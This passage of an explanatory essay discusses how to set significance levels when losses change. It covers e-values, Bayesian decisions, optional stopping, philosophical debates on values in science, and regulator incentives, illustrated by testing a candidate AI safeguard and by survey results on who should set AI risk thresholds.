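| Ordinary test, level fixed at 0.05 | 1.32 points | 80% |
| p-value cut-offs for three listed losses | 1.66 points | 67% |
| Likelihood ratio of at least 20 | 1.96 points | 52% |

To raise the power of the last rule to 80%, the developer would need about 3,000 prompts instead of 1,580. Grünwald calculates that a 95% confidence interval that remains valid when the loss changes is at least about 1.4 times as wide as the usual one.

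E-values are also less widely available than p-values. Grünwald notes that good ones exist for common tasks such as comparing two proportions, but not yet for some standard regression models. In the safeguard example, the likelihood ratio relies on the normal curve. Its average under the null hypothesis depends heavily on rare, extreme results, which the curve may approximate poorly. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) develops post-hoc p-values and intervals that are valid for large samples under weaker assumptions.

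### The dispute over the guarantee

Statisticians disagree about what a test with a data-dependent level should guarantee. Koning shows that the most natural guarantee is too strict to be useful. It requires that whenever an analyst claims a level of 0.01, the chance of a false rejection is at most 1%. Suppose an analyst rejects only when p is at most 0.01 but, when rejecting, cautiously reports the level as 0.02. This procedure is more conservative than an ordinary test at 0.01, yet it fails the requirement because the analyst rejects every time the reported level is 0.02.

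Some researchers instead require the overall chance of a false rejection to be no higher than the average reported level, including levels reported for non-significant results. In *Axioms for validity*, Koning (2026) found a serious loophole in this requirement. An analyst could report a level of 1 for every non-significant result and then claim significance at 0.05 about 51% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. The average reported level would also be about 51%, so the analyst would meet the requirement.

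Koning defends the average ratio by proving that it is the only criterion that meets three conditions:

- Validity depends only on how often the analyst reports each decision.
- With a fixed level, the criterion agrees with ordinary testing.
- If the analyst picks a level at random, without using the data, a choice among valid tests is valid and a choice among invalid tests is invalid.

The third condition is the most open to dispute, because ordinary p-values fail a similar one. Koning describes two invalid p-values. One falls below 0.01 twice as often as it should, and the other falls below 0.05 in 8% of cases. If the analyst tosses a fair coin to decide which one to report, the result is a valid p-value. In Koning's view, the choice between p-values and e-values depends on whether picking at random between invalid measures of evidence should ever produce a valid one. A developer that cares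 only about the error rate of its whole release process could reasonably accept the coin toss. Koning's result also depends on treating all non-significant outcomes as the same decision, which he acknowledges is a modelling choice.

Whichever side is right, a post-hoc p-value of 0.044 doesn't mean that only 4.4% of such findings are false. Grünwald warns against this reading, and Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues stress that a limit on average risk differs fundamentally from a limit on the error rate. Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues don't recommend one over the other, but Chugg, Lardy and colleagues favour the limit on risk, partly because expected loss has been the standard measure in decision theory since Wald. Their argument is strong for a developer that already thinks in terms of losses when choosing between safeguards, but weaker for a published claim, because readers will probably want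 to know how often such claims are wrong.

### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian analysis can handle changing losses without special adjustments. The developer calculates the probability that the candidate is useless, then picks the action with the lowest expected loss under the losses that apply at the time. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues prove that this minimises the average loss under the prior, even if the losses were chosen after seeing the data.

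With even prior odds, the probability that the candidate is useless is 4.2% after the two-point improvement, so the developer should adopt it if the loss ratio is below 22.8. The e-value rule gives the same answer if the developer sets the limit equal to the loss from wrongly keeping the incumbent, as Grünwald suggests. In this case, the rule reduces power only relative to a fixed level of 0.05, since a likelihood ratio of 20 is already the best threshold for a loss ratio of 20 and even prior odds.

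The two methods differ when the prior odds are uneven. If nine in ten earlier candidates were useless, this one has a 28% chance of being useless, and the Bayesian developer should adopt it only if the loss ratio is below 2.5. The e-value rule does not use this record.

The Bayesian and e-value rules also differ when wider use increases both losses. If the number of users grows fivefold, extra refusals and successful attacks may both increase fivefold. The loss ratio then stays the same, and so does the Bayesian threshold. Under the e-value rule, the limit was fixed before the test, so the developer needs five times as much evidence. Before switching to e-values, the developer should therefore check whether the change in losses affects their ratio.

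The disadvantage of the Bayesian method is that its protection against useless candidates depends on the prior. A developer that starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the candidate needs only a ninth of the evidence it would need at even odds. Its expected loss from a useless candidate could then be up to nine times the limit that the e-value rule guarantees.

### Looking at the data repeatedly

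Checking results as they come in and stopping when they look good is a different problem from changing losses, because the level can stay at 0.05 while the sample size depends on the data. If the developer runs an ordinary test after every 400 prompts and adopts the candidate the first time the p-value is at most 0.05, a useless candidate passes about 12% of the time within 1,600 prompts. With no limit on the number of prompts, it is certain to pass eventually. Ramdas and Wang link much of the recent reproducibility crisis in science to this kind of misuse of p-values.

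If the developer knows when it will want to check the results, it can use alpha spending, which divides the significance level among the planned analyses. Chugg, Gauthier and colleagues object that this gives each analysis much less power, but an uneven division can keep the overall reduction in power small. Suppose the developer tests at 0.01 after 800 prompts and at 0.04 after 1,600. It would detect a true two-point improvement at least 77% of the time, compared with 80% for a single test, and could stop halfway in 29% of cases. Alpha spending doesn't help if the losses change, because the developer still has to fix the overall level in advance.

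An e-value that protects against changing losses does not always protect against repeated looks at the data. For example, a quantity that equals 20 when the p-value is at most 0.05 and zero otherwise is a valid e-value if the sample size is fixed in advance. If the developer recalculates it after every 400 prompts and stops when it reaches 20, a useless candidate again passes 12% of the time.

The likelihood ratio for a fixed two-point alternative does protect against both. If the candidate is useless, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it. If the true improvement is two points, the ratio reaches 20 after about 1,530 prompts on average, which is close to the 1,580 that an ordinary test needs for 80% power. More generally, Grünwald notes that e-values can often match the power of ordinary tests, but usually only if the tester may stop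 early or continue. The developer still needs a maximum sample size, because the ratio will probably never reach 20 if the candidate is useless.

The developer can also decide to run a second test after seeing the first result, then multiply the two e-values. In the original example, the one-point improvement gave an e-value of 1. If the developer ran 1,600 new prompts and observed a two-point improvement, the combined e-value would be 1 × 22.8 = 22.8, enough to claim significance at the 0.05 level.

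## Whose losses count, and the case for a common level

The thresholds so far have depended on the losses of one developer making one decision. A published test result has many readers, who rarely share those losses. With its loss ratio of 1/4, the developer should adopt the candidate safeguard, but a school with a ratio of 4 should keep the incumbent. If the developer reports only that the candidate passed at its own level of 0.243, the school learns little it can use. A developer can also choose losses that justify the release it already wants. Both problems favor a common level such as 0.05, which readers know in advance and developers can't adjust.

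### Conclusions and decisions

The American statistician John Tukey defended a common standard in a 1955 talk, published in 1960. He worried that decision theory would take over all of statistics. As Lakens (2022) explains in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, Tukey defined a decision as a choice to "act for the present as if" something were true. This can be sensible even when the evidence is weak. People can also act on two incompatible assumptions at once, for example by booking a train for a holiday in three months and buying life insurance in case they die tomorrow.

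Tukey defined a conclusion as a statement that researchers accept until unusually strong evidence against it appears. They reach it without considering the consequences of any particular use, and other researchers then build on it. Tukey therefore wanted low error rates for conclusions, whereas someone making a decision can accept a high risk of error if the expected gain is positive.

His reason was mainly practical. There are now too many scientists to meet in one room and agree on what to do, so they need statements they can pass on to strangers. *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving* (Esarey, 2013) quotes Tukey's remark that a scientist "is helped little" by knowing what another scientist decided in a different situation with different evidence.

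On this view, the developer can use two levels for the same data. It can adopt the candidate because the p-value of 0.106 is below its own level of 0.243, and still not publish a claim that the candidate works better, because 0.106 is above the common level of 0.05. The common level protects readers who had no say in the losses the developer used to set its own level.

Esarey doubts the distinction is so clean, because in practice the tests Tukey associated with conclusions are mathematically identical to those he associated with decisions, and researchers have to decide which procedure to use for drawing conclusions. Esarey adds that significance testing has failed to produce the kind of conclusions Tukey wanted. Lakens, who finds the distinction more useful, admits that researchers often build on findings that haven't been established with low error rates. Tukey's argument explains why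 readers need a common standard, but it doesn't show that 0.05 is strict enough. In the earlier example with 1,100 candidate safeguards, 38% of those that passed at 0.05 were useless.

### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Philosophers have disagreed about whether scientists can ignore the consequences of being wrong when they are only drawing conclusions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be.

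Rudner argued that people should demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered whether the Manhattan Project scientists had asked how probable it must be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and what probability they had required. If Rudner is right, using a common level of 0.05 is not neutral, because it means applying the same judgement about the seriousness of errors to drugs and belt buckles.

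Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, and concluded that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. The hypothesis that the batch is free of active virus does not specify whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys. The evidence could be strong enough for a vet to use it on monkeys but too weak for a physician to use it on children, so a single verdict would be wrong for one of them. Adopting the losses of the most cautious reader would not help, because the verdict would be too strict for everyone else. Jeffrey wanted scientists to report a probability and let the physician and vet each decide. His argument counts against a common level as much as against one calculated from a single developer's losses.

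Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, which again requires a judgement that the evidence is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his proposal looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws and don't attach probabilities to them.

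A more immediate difficulty for the safeguard is that the probability that the candidate is no better depends on the reader's prior odds. It can be 50% for one reader and 90% for another, so there is no single probability to report.

The philosopher Heather Douglas later extended Rudner's argument. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, quotes her 2000 discussion of animal tests on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Too many false positives make dioxins look more harmful than they are and lead to overregulation, while too many false negatives lead to underregulation. Douglas concluded that anyone who sets a significance level ought to weigh these consequences, including those outside science. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she describes how earlier philosophers tried to confine values to the discovery of hypotheses, and argues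 that they could not keep values entirely out of the justification of hypotheses.

Value judgements can also affect the data before anyone calculates a probability. Suppose 12 of the 90 harmful answers that only the incumbent gave were borderline cases. If the judge had counted them as harmless, the estimated improvement would have been 0.25 points instead of 1, and z would have been 0.32 instead of 1.25. Whether to count a borderline answer as harmful depends partly on which mistake would be worse, so a developer that reports only a probability has still made a value judgement for its readers.

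This problem is hardest to avoid for scientists who advise governments. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* accepts the criticism of Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for these advisers. It argues that, for practical reasons, they can't avoid value judgements when they communicate their results.

Manski objects that philosophers writing about these errors have wrongly assumed that a scientist must accept one hypothesis and reject the others. He overlooks Jeffrey, who rejected the same assumption 70 years earlier. But Manski adds a way to act when people can't agree on a probability. The decision-maker lists every possibility consistent with the data and with credible assumptions, then chooses the action with the smallest maximum regret. A researcher can report that list without knowing the readers' losses. Readers still need a measure of welfare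 to calculate regret, and Manski cites the economist Paul Samuelson, who thought society should choose that measure rather than economists.

### Losses that suit the developer

A developer that sets its own losses can get almost any threshold it wants. Kyburg (1977), in *Decisions, Conclusions, and Utilities*, pointed out that people who can freely adjust the losses and prior probabilities can make any admissible decision rule (one that no other rule beats on both errors) look correct. The theory then gives no guidance. In the safeguard test, at even prior odds, the best level is 0.01 with a loss ratio of 15 and 0.5 with a ratio of 1/23.

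Kyburg's partial remedy was to use earlier evidence to limit the prior probabilities to a range. Outsiders could limit the losses in the same way. If they required a loss ratio between 1/4 and 1/2 at even odds, the developer could choose only levels between 0.17 and 0.24. The p-value of 0.106 would pass at any level in that range, so the developer's choice would not affect the decision.

A common significance level prevents the developer from choosing alpha, but the developer can still choose the sample size, the metric and the set of prompts. The main advantage of a common level is that outsiders can check it easily, whereas they would need to know a lot about the developer's business to check the developer's losses.

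### A level that deters bad products

Tetenov has a stronger argument for a fixed level, because it doesn't depend on convention. In his model, a regulator deters companies from testing products they know to be useless by keeping α below c/b, where c is the cost of the test and b is the value of approval. The regulator has to commit publicly to the level before companies decide whether to test. If a test costs 1 and approval is worth 20, α must be below 0.05. A company whose good product has an 80% chance of passing expects a profit of 0.8 × 20 − 1 = 15, so it still tests the product. A much stricter level would reject more good products without deterring any more bad ones.

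The earlier calculations took the share of useless candidates as given, but in this model it depends on the threshold. Suppose a regulator expects equal numbers of useful and useless safeguards and has a loss ratio of 1/4, so it sets the threshold at 0.243. If approval brings a reward of 20 and a test costs 1, a vendor can expect a profit of 3.9 from submitting a safeguard it knows is useless. If vendors responded by submitting 20 useless safeguards for every good one, 83% of the approved safeguards would be useless, and the expected loss per good safeguard submitted would be 1.25 times the loss from one missed improvement. With a threshold just below 0.05, vendors would expect to lose money on useless safeguards and would not submit them, and the expected loss would be 0.20 on the same scale.

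Deterrence also makes Wald's minimax principle usable. Companies don't test products they know to be bad, so the regulator's worst expected loss is zero. A regulator with a prior distribution over product quality would choose a more lenient level, because it would accept some slightly harmful products to approve more good ones. That regulator's best level approaches c/b as the share of potential proposals that are bad approaches 100%. Tetenov thinks such pessimism is often reasonable, since almost anyone can come up with a worthless proposal. If a strict test is already in place, the regulator can't see how many bad proposals it has deterred.

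Repeated attempts don't defeat the deterrent as long as each one costs as much as the first. If one attempt at passing a useless product loses money on average, ten attempts will also lose money on average.

This argument supports a level fixed in advance, but the right level varies with the product. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimated it for the last stage of drug trials. The average trial cost $119.2 million. Tetenov did not have profits for individual drugs, so he valued approval at about $802 million, the average research spending per approved drug. This gave a deterrent level of 14.9%. For drugs in the top tenth by sales, which earn 5.5 times as much as the average, it was 2.7%. On these figures, a common level of 5% is stricter than necessary for an average drug, but would let a company profit from testing a useless drug with very high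 potential sales.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with a $10 million trial that has a 5% Type I error rate and 80% power. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average, so it does not run the trial. If approval is worth $1 billion, it can expect to gain $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective. Lowering the Type I error rate to 0.5% would again deter companies with ineffective drugs.

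Bates and colleagues propose an alternative for a regulator that doesn't know how much a product could earn. The regulator caps the company's profit at the cost of the trial multiplied by an e-value. A company with an ineffective drug then can't expect to earn more than it spent, however large the market. If a $10 million trial gave a likelihood ratio of 22.8, the cap would be $228 million, and with a ratio of 1 the company could only recover its costs. An AI regulator could similarly limit how many customers a vendor may serve until the evidence is stronger. Such limits also deter cautious companies, but may discourage some that have good products.

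Deterrence is harder for AI systems because testing them is much cheaper than running drug trials. At the earlier price of $1 per prompt, the safeguard test costs $1,600. If approval is worth $1 million to a vendor, the deterrent level is 0.0016, and at that level a safeguard with a true two-point improvement would pass only a third of the time. The regulator could instead charge a fee of $48,400, which would raise the vendor's total cost to $50,000 and the deterrent level to 0.05. Tetenov notes that a regulator tied to a conventional level can change costs and rewards in this way, and gives the example of the US Orphan Drug Act, which tried to make trials cheaper and approval more valuable for drugs that treat rare conditions.

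The incentive argument therefore supports a common level when applicants have similar costs and rewards, know much more than the regulator, and could easily produce many useless products, but different levels when rewards vary widely. It matters less for an internal team, so a developer comparing its own safeguards should calculate the level from its losses.

### Applicants who differ

The more recent *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) drops the assumption that every company knows exactly how good its product is. Instead, a company has only private beliefs about whether its product works, and the regulator chooses a p-value threshold while anticipating which companies will apply. The paper shows how to calculate a critical threshold. On each side of it, the regulator's errors either steadily rise or steadily fall, which makes the best threshold easier to find. Hossain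 and colleagues checked the model against public data on drug approvals.

A regulator can also let applicants reveal what they know. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) describes a menu of contracts from which each applicant, acting in its own interest, picks the threshold that is best for its type. *Truthful and Admissible Principal--Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026) develops contracts meant to deter bad applicants and draw out private information when the regulator knows less about how the data arise. With either method, a regulator can set the same rules for everyone without requiring the same significance level.

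For AI products, however, a company may be able to get around rules that have several requirements. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) consider a regulator that sees only a model's outputs and wants to deter every non-compliant provider while still attracting every compliant one. They prove that this is possible only if any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant and a technical condition on boundary cases holds.

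A checklist usually fails this condition. Suppose a regulator requires an attack success rate below 10% and an over-refusal rate below 5%. One model has rates of 14% and 1%, and another has rates of 2% and 7%, so neither complies. If the provider sends each request to one of the two at random, the average rates are 8% and 4%, which meet both limits although neither model has improved. The regulator can prevent this by tightening the rules, but it would then reject some providers that do comply.

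### Who should set the losses for an AI release

The developer knows most about its product, but it doesn't bear all the losses. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of sample size, that missing a two-point improvement causes $100,000 of harm and a pointless adoption causes $25,000. Suppose also that the developer bears the whole loss from a pointless adoption, because annoyed users leave, but only a tenth of the harm from successful attacks. Its own loss ratio is then 2.5 instead of 1/4, and its best level is 0.053 instead of 0.243. It would keep the incumbent after the one-point improvement, although adopting the candidate would be better for everyone taken together. Self-interest makes the developer's threshold too strict in this case, but would make it too lenient when the developer is deciding whether to release a profitable new model.

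A regulator can consider harm to strangers, but it has its own incentives. The public is likely to blame it for approving a product that causes a disaster, and less likely to notice the benefits lost when it rejects a product. The people most affected know best how the harms would change their lives, but many would need help interpreting the evidence.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should set limits for such systems. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part in September and October 2024. The table shows their average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

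| Who should set the thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

Respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). They gave only moderate support to justifying a limit on risk by expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). On average, they were neutral about automatically barring the release of a system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they considered current risk estimates unreliable.

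Those questions were about dangerous capabilities and levels of risk, not significance levels. Schuett and colleagues also acknowledge that a survey about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. The results are still relevant to setting losses, because a developer with a conflict of interest can distort a loss ratio as easily as a limit on risk.

Companies' safety frameworks answer only part of the question. Schuett and colleagues report that in 2025 the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used capability thresholds, which link what a model can do to the safeguards it needs, and included commitments to pause if the company can't put adequate safeguards in place. A capability threshold does not by itself specify an acceptable probability of harm or how strong the evidence for a safeguard must be. The experts agreed that it was still unclear which safeguards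 are adequate for which capabilities (1.13).

The survey also covered a rule from other safety-critical industries that comes closer to specifying a loss ratio. Under this rule, a company must reduce any risk that is neither clearly acceptable nor clearly unacceptable, unless the burden of doing so is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The experts supported the rule for AI (0.90), but its effect depends on what "grossly" means. If a regulator set the factor at ten, a developer would have to adopt a safeguard even when its side effects were up to ten times as bad as the harm it prevented. On the estimates for the candidate safeguard, the break-even value of one successful attack would fall from 5,000 wrongful refusals to 500.

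A panel could reasonably set a range of acceptable loss ratios for each kind of harm, and the developer could calculate its threshold from a ratio within that range. An outside body could then check the calculation. The panel wouldn't need to understand each test, and the developer couldn't choose a ratio just to get a particular product released.

### A report for readers with different losses

Whoever sets the developer's losses, other readers will have their own. Gelman (2024), in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing*, separates summarising research, publishing it and making decisions. He opposes screening results by statistical significance, but thinks it can be useful to know how many standard errors an estimate is from zero. A developer can report that information along with its own decision and the losses behind it. For the attack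 data, the report might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 1,600 paired prompts; 90 beat only the incumbent and 74 beat only the candidate |
| Estimate | Attack success falls by 1.0 point |
| Standard error | 0.8 points |
| Possibilities considered | No change, or a two-point fall, equally likely before the test |
| Assumed loss ratio | 1/4 |
| Decision | Adopt the candidate |
| Loss ratio at which the decision flips | 1 |

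The last entry, the break-even loss ratio, is the likelihood ratio divided by the prior odds of the null hypothesis. Here the likelihood ratio is 1 and the prior odds are even, so the break-even loss ratio is 1. A reader who shares the developer's assumptions should adopt the candidate if wrongly adopting it would be less bad than wrongly keeping the incumbent. The school with a ratio of 4 can see that it should keep the incumbent. Readers can also see how close the decision was, and if the developer had assumed a ratio of 0.95, they would have good reason to ask where that number came from.

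Readers who disagree with the other assumptions need the estimate and standard error to calculate their own break-even ratio. The next table shows how much this ratio can change.

| Reader's assumptions before the test | Adopt if the loss ratio is below |
|---|---|
| No change or a one-point fall, equally likely | 2.2 |
| No change or a two-point fall, equally likely | 1 |
| No change or a three-point fall, equally likely | 0.10 |
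| No change nine times as likely as a two-point fall | 0.11 |
| Every difference, good or bad, equally plausible | 8.5 |

A reader with the developer's loss ratio of 1/4 would adopt the candidate under three of these five sets of assumptions, so the developer should publish its assumptions along with the break-even ratio. The same format works for over-refusal and other metrics if the report also gives the break-even exchange rate between one harm and another.

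This format fits Esarey's proposed definition of a conclusion as a hypothesis that an overwhelming majority of the scientific community would accept on the available evidence. He and Nathan Danneman recommend measuring a result's "substantive robustness", the degree to which readers with different standards would agree that it matters.

For the safeguard, suppose readers have loss ratios between 1/4 and 20 but agree on even odds and a two-point alternative. They would all adopt the candidate after an observed improvement of at least 1.96 points, and all keep the incumbent after one below 0.56 points. An improvement of 1.96 points corresponds to a one-sided significance level of 0.007, so a common level for claims addressed to all these readers would need to be much stricter than 0.05. An improvement that barely passed at 0.05 would have a break-even ratio of 2.7 and would not convince the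 school.

The observed improvement of one point falls between the two limits, so the developer can justify adopting the candidate for its own use but can't expect every reader to agree. With 6,400 prompts, readers would disagree over a narrower range of estimates, from 0.89 to 1.24 points. They would still disagree about an estimate of exactly one point, because its likelihood ratio would still be 1.
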